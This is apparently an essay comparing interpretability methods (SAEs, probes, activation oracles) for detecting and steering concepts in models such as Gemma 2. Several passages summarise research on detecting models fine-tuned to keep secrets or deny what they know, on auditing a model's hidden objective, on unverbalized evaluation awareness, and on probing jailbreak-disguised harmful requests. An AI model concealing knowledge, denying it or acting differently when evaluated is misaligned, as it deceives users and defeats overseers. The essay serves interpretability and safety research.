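The easiest way to change a model's behaviour is to ask for the change in the prompt. Fine-tuning takes more work because it trains the model on examples of the behaviour. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute, keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices that are added to them.

Mean differences and linear probes both require activations from labelled examples. You can steer with a mean difference, or use it as a detector by taking its dot product with an activation h. A linear probe computes a similar score, w · h + b, but training chooses the weights w to classify the examples as accurately as possible, which can make w a poor direction for steering.

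Suppose a concept adds 1 to the first of two coordinates, and something unrelated adds the same random amount n to both. Activations are then (1 + n, n) with the concept and (n, n) without it. The mean difference is (1, 0), which is what the concept adds. The best probe has weights (1, −1), because subtracting the second coordinate cancels n. But steering along (1, −1) also lowers the second coordinate, which the concept doesn't change.

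A newer alternative is the activation oracle, a language model that takes activations as input and answers questions about them in words.

### AxBench

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared most of these methods on the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, at two layers each. They took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope features and had a language model write texts containing each concept. The supervised methods had 144 training examples per concept, while the SAE method had none and used the feature with the matching label.

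In the detection task, each method scored new texts for the concept. Some texts were deliberately difficult because they used a related word in a different sense. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is chance. In the steering task, the model answered ten ordinary instructions per concept at each of 14 strengths. Half of the instructions determined the best strength and the other half provided the score. These are the averages over all four layers:

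| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen on the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

ReFT-r1 is the researchers' own method, which trains one direction for detection and steering together.

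Using the training texts to choose the SAE's feature raised its detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so most of its deficit comes from using the wrong feature. Wu and colleagues note that Neuronpedia's labels tend to describe single tokens and miss more abstract ideas. Even with the better feature, the SAE only matches a classifier that counts words.

Choosing a feature that detects the concept better did not improve steering. The linear probe was one of the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE. This result is consistent with the two-coordinate example.

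The steering score is the harmonic mean of a language model's ratings for concept, instruction and fluency (each 0, 1 or 2),

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

and is zero if any rating is zero. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give two examples from Gemma 2 9B. When steered with an alcohol feature and asked how to say "good evening" in French, the model answered correctly and then added a warning about excessive drinking. Its ratings were 2 for concept, 2 for instruction and 1 for fluency, so the score was 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. When steered with a China feature and asked what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, it recommended sights in Beijing. The ratings were 2, 0 and 1, so the score was zero. An ordinary average would have given the second answer 1.0.

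An answer that never mentions the concept also scores zero, so a feature scores above zero only when the steering is neither too weak nor too strong. The SAE's average of 0.165 could mean that one answer in nine scored 1.5 and the rest scored zero. Scoring answers this way makes sense if you want a useful chatbot. But in an interpretability experiment, the Beijing answer is good evidence that the feature promotes talk of China, even though it scores zero on the benchmark.

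AxBench also tests each feature and its label together. If the label is wrong, the feature steers the model towards something else and the SAE scores badly. The supervised methods avoid this problem because they learn from texts written to match the label.

### Better features, labels and tuning

Jørgensen and Hansen tested whether poor labels were making SAEs perform worse. They labeled features with tags, such as "baseball", that people had given to posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums, rather than asking a language model for labels. For each feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active and checked how well a high share predicted each tag. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with very low output scores, then kept the 50 best matches from the rest.

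They clamped each feature at 20 different strengths and chose the best one for each. On several forums, the SAE steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as the LoRA baseline, which scored about 0.6 on this model in AxBench. It was still worse than prompting. Three differences from AxBench could explain the improvement:

- **Tuning** probably explains little of it. When Jørgensen and Hansen evaluated 100 random features with their Neuronpedia labels, the scores were close to those in AxBench. They write that AxBench used one strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing a strength for each concept, so the procedures were more alike than this suggests.
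- **Better features** explain some of it. The selected features steered better than random ones even when both kept their Neuronpedia labels. Most of this advantage remained without the output-score filter.
- **Better labels** probably explain much of the rest, partly because the new labels were simpler. Prompting also improved with them, which suggests that the concepts were easier to work into an answer.

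The SAE nearly matched prompting on the concept rating alone, so most of the remaining gap must come from fluency and following the instruction. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than in a product.

The judge may also have underrated some steered answers. With an ornithology feature amplified, Gemma wrote that Walt Disney began life as a "mousey-looking bird" and grew up among finches, but the judge gave the answer a concept score of 0.

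Because of the selection, the result shows only that some features steer well. An experimenter who needs a particular concept may find no good feature for it. The method also failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B well.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, provide clearer evidence that the choice of features matters. They trained 90 SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B, using five SAE types and six levels of L0, and scored their steering with AxBench's method. To choose features, they turned each one up and measured the change in the log probability of the model's top prediction. A large change in either direction marked a feature as promising. These are the average steering scores:

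| Features used | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

All three rows use the same labelling method, so better labelling can't explain the gains. Some of the improvement may come from dropping concepts that are hard to steer towards. Wang and colleagues also tried several subsets of features for each SAE and kept the subset that steered best, which would inflate the score in the last row unless they measured it on new prompts.

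The paper reports a 52.5% average improvement over selection by output score, but the table implies about 30%. The 52.5% figure seems to be the difference in percentage points between two gains, each measured from the unselected baseline.

Gemma Scope 2 offers many SAEs, but how interpretable an SAE's features are only weakly predicts how well it steers. Wang and colleagues measured interpretability by how well a language model could predict from a feature's label which texts would activate the feature. They compared this with steering performance using Kendall's tau, which is the share of SAE pairs that the two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Tau was 0.30, so the more interpretable SAE also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

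The link was strongest, at 0.54, for SAEs with an L0 of about 50, which is within the range recommended for Gemma Scope 2. But there were only 15 SAEs at each L0, spread over three language models, so differences between the models may explain part of the link. When Wang and colleagues selected features by their effect on confidence, tau across all 90 SAEs fell to 0.08 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Interpretability scores are therefore a poor reason to prefer one SAE over another if you plan to select features by their effects.

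### Detecting a concept you can name

The best-known negative result on reading activations came from Google DeepMind, which had made Gemma Scope. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported on probes that detect harmful intent in requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The requests included some harmful ones disguised with jailbreaks and some harmless ones that looked dangerous, such as a request to count the words in a harmful prompt. The final test used new datasets and new jailbreaks.

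They expected SAEs to do well on this test. A probe limited to a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in the training data, so it should generalise better. The results were the opposite:

- A linear probe on the raw activations had an AUROC of 0.999 on the new data.
- The best single SAE feature could not even fit the training data.
- A probe on about 20 features fitted the training data and worked on similar requests, but did distinctly worse on the new data.
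- Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

Some of the information was in the reconstruction error. On familiar requests, a linear probe trained on Gemma Scope's reconstructions had an AUROC 0.002 lower than one trained on the original activations. The gap was 0.048 on the new data, so a test on familiar requests alone would have missed nearly all of this loss.

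The team concluded that SAEs were unlikely to be "a magic bullet" and made research on them a lower priority, though it expected them to remain useful for some tasks. Google DeepMind still released Gemma Scope 2 nine months later.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found much the same on 113 classification tasks with Gemma 2 9B, which suggests that the result is not specific to harmful intent. The researchers tested whether adding SAE probes to five standard kinds of classifier improved performance when the best method for each task was chosen on validation data. Under normal conditions, this procedure chose SAE probes for 14 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes gave no average benefit when training examples were scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong. They often did worse than logistic regression when the test texts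 differed from the training texts.

A feature for the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English texts but only 0.64 on French ones, because it was inactive on the French phrase. This failure is particularly relevant to steering because if steering made Gemma switch languages or adopt an unusual style, a feature could become inactive even though its concept was still present.

Kantamneni and colleagues also show that a weak baseline can make an SAE look better than it is. They first let SAE probes use each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text, while ordinary probes used only the last token. The SAE probes won on 19.6% of tasks. When ordinary probes could also use the whole text, through a simple attention mechanism, the SAE probes won on 8.7%. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, two of the researchers describe their results as "substantially more negative"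 than those they had posted a few months earlier.

Sam Marks of Anthropic objected that such experiments don't test the main claims about SAEs. Even if an SAE found every concept perfectly, a classifier that uses only a few of them might not generalise better than an ordinary probe. Marks thinks a fairer test would let a person read the features' labels and choose which ones the classifier may use.

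Kantamneni and colleagues tried something similar on three of the tasks where SAE probes generalised badly, using a language model to rank features by relevance. On two of the tasks, keeping only the most relevant feature raised AUROC on the shifted texts by 0.024 and 0.052. These gains were small compared with the losses from the shift, so irrelevant features were not the main problem. But this is a small test, and better features or a human judge might produce larger gains.

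### Asking another model

Once trained, activation oracles also need no labelled examples of the concept, and you can ask them almost anything. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) made them by fine-tuning copies of language models, including the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, on about a million examples. The oracles learned to answer questions about system prompts, classify texts and predict nearby words, using only activations from the original model.

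To ask about an activation v, you put a placeholder token in the oracle's prompt and add v to the oracle's own activation h at that position:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ v/‖v‖

In effect, you steer the oracle with v at a relative strength of 1 and ask what it represents.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the Gemma oracle on models that other researchers had fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On models that had learned the user's gender but denied knowing it, the oracle beat SAEs, which had been the best earlier internal method. On two of three secret-keeping tasks, it also matched or beat the best method that didn't use the internals. That method was to have the model complete a user message beginning with words such as "The secret is".

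Oracles may be useful for steering because they can read differences between activations. Karvonen and colleagues gave an oracle the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's, and it could often identify the topic of the fine-tuning, such as risky financial advice. You could also give an oracle a steering vector, or the difference between steered and unsteered activations at a later layer. But the formula discards the vector's length, so an oracle's output can't directly show whether the change was large or small.

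An oracle can also miss a concept that is present. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts, and distinguishes whether an activation contains information from whether the oracle can put it into words. An oracle's failure to report a concept is therefore weak evidence that the concept is absent. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) cites a March 2026 post by Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda titled "Current activation oracles are hard to use".

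The wording of the question can also influence the answer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used an oracle to ask whether a model believed it was "in evaluation or in deployment". The experimenters asked with the options in both orders and averaged the results, because the oracle might favour whichever option came last.

The method is still changing quickly. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, worked on oracles that read several layers. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) used an oracle that reads every layer of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model.

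These studies mostly concern fine-tuned or ordinary models, so the results may not carry over to strongly steered activations. An oracle will usually give a fluent answer to any question, even about an activation unlike those in its training data, so it needs the same controls as an SAE readout. If it gives the same answer for the unsteered activation plus the steering vector, the answer may only reflect the vector you injected.

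### Finding something unexpected

You can't use a probe to discover that steering towards flattery also made Gemma more religious unless you thought to train one for religion. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the difference between testing for known concepts and discovering unknown ones explains much of the disagreement about SAEs. In AxBench and the probing studies, researchers choose a concept and test how well a method detects or produces it. SAEs have done better when researchers start with a question and use the SAE to find the concepts that answer it.

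In one of their main examples, the researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of news headlines and selected features that predicted how many readers engaged with each headline. They then had a language model name those features. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model directly or using topic models, and human raters found the hypotheses more helpful.

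The other main example used transcoders, close relatives of SAEs, to study how a language model writes rhyming couplets. When the first line ended in "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line. Interventions confirmed that the model was planning its rhyme. A researcher could have trained a probe for "rabbit", but only after guessing that the model planned ahead and which word it had planned.

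Peng and colleagues also point out that an unreliable feature does less harm in discovery than in detection. A feature that misses half of the headlines about protests is a bad detector, but it can still lead you to the hypothesis that such headlines get more attention. You can then test that hypothesis by labeling the headlines directly, without relying on the feature.

OpenAI's toxic persona feature is more closely related to steering. The researchers found it by comparing models before and after training, without specifying a persona in advance. A mean difference could have given them a direction that separated the models, but not a label for that direction or a breakdown of it into parts.

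Simpler methods sometimes lead to the same discoveries, which weakens the argument for SAEs. Smith and colleagues, however, used SAE features to find a flaw in their data, where only the harmless examples contained questions, and they doubt they would have noticed it with linear probes alone. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of human and AI writing, in which the AI texts were more likely to end with a full stop. They first noticed it through an SAE feature, but then ran an ordinary classifier over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that the classifier responded most strongly to punctuation.

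Marks cites an exercise in which teams tried to uncover a model's hidden objective. SAEs had seemed impressive until searching the training data by meaning turned out to work well too. A member of the DeepMind team replied that SAEs could still help generate hypotheses, but that it was unclear whether they did so better than methods that use only a model's output.

Some of these baselines were run after researchers had learned from the SAE what to look for, and a punctuation classifier is easier to recognise when you already suspect punctuation. A fairer comparison would give separate teams the same steered model, one with an SAE and the others with probes, an oracle or only the text. It would count the real side effects each team finds in a fixed time, as well as the false leads, because an SAE can produce thousands of them.

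### Using the methods together

If your goal is only to make Gemma more concise or more critical, prompting is the method to try first. It also provides a useful comparison for steering, though it can't replace steering when you want to know what an added vector does inside the model. You can prompt an unsteered model to flatter the user, steer another run until it flatters about as much, and read the same later-layer features in both. Features that rise in both runs are probably related to flattery or its wording, while those that rise only under steering may be side effects of the vector.

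A linear probe should be the default for a concept you can name. Like an SAE, it needs the later-layer control, because the added vector directly changes the probe's score. For example, if you steer along a mean-difference direction and use the same unit vector as the detector, the score at the injection layer rises by exactly the steering strength.

An SAE is most useful for listing other things that steering may have changed. For example, if a feature labelled as religious language rises when you steer towards flattery, you can count religious words in the answers, then train a probe on ordinary religious and secular texts and apply it at a later layer with the same control. If both show the change, your conclusion no longer depends on the SAE's label, threshold or choice of dictionary. If neither does, you have spent an hour or two on a false lead, which is reasonable when the SAE is already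 available for free.
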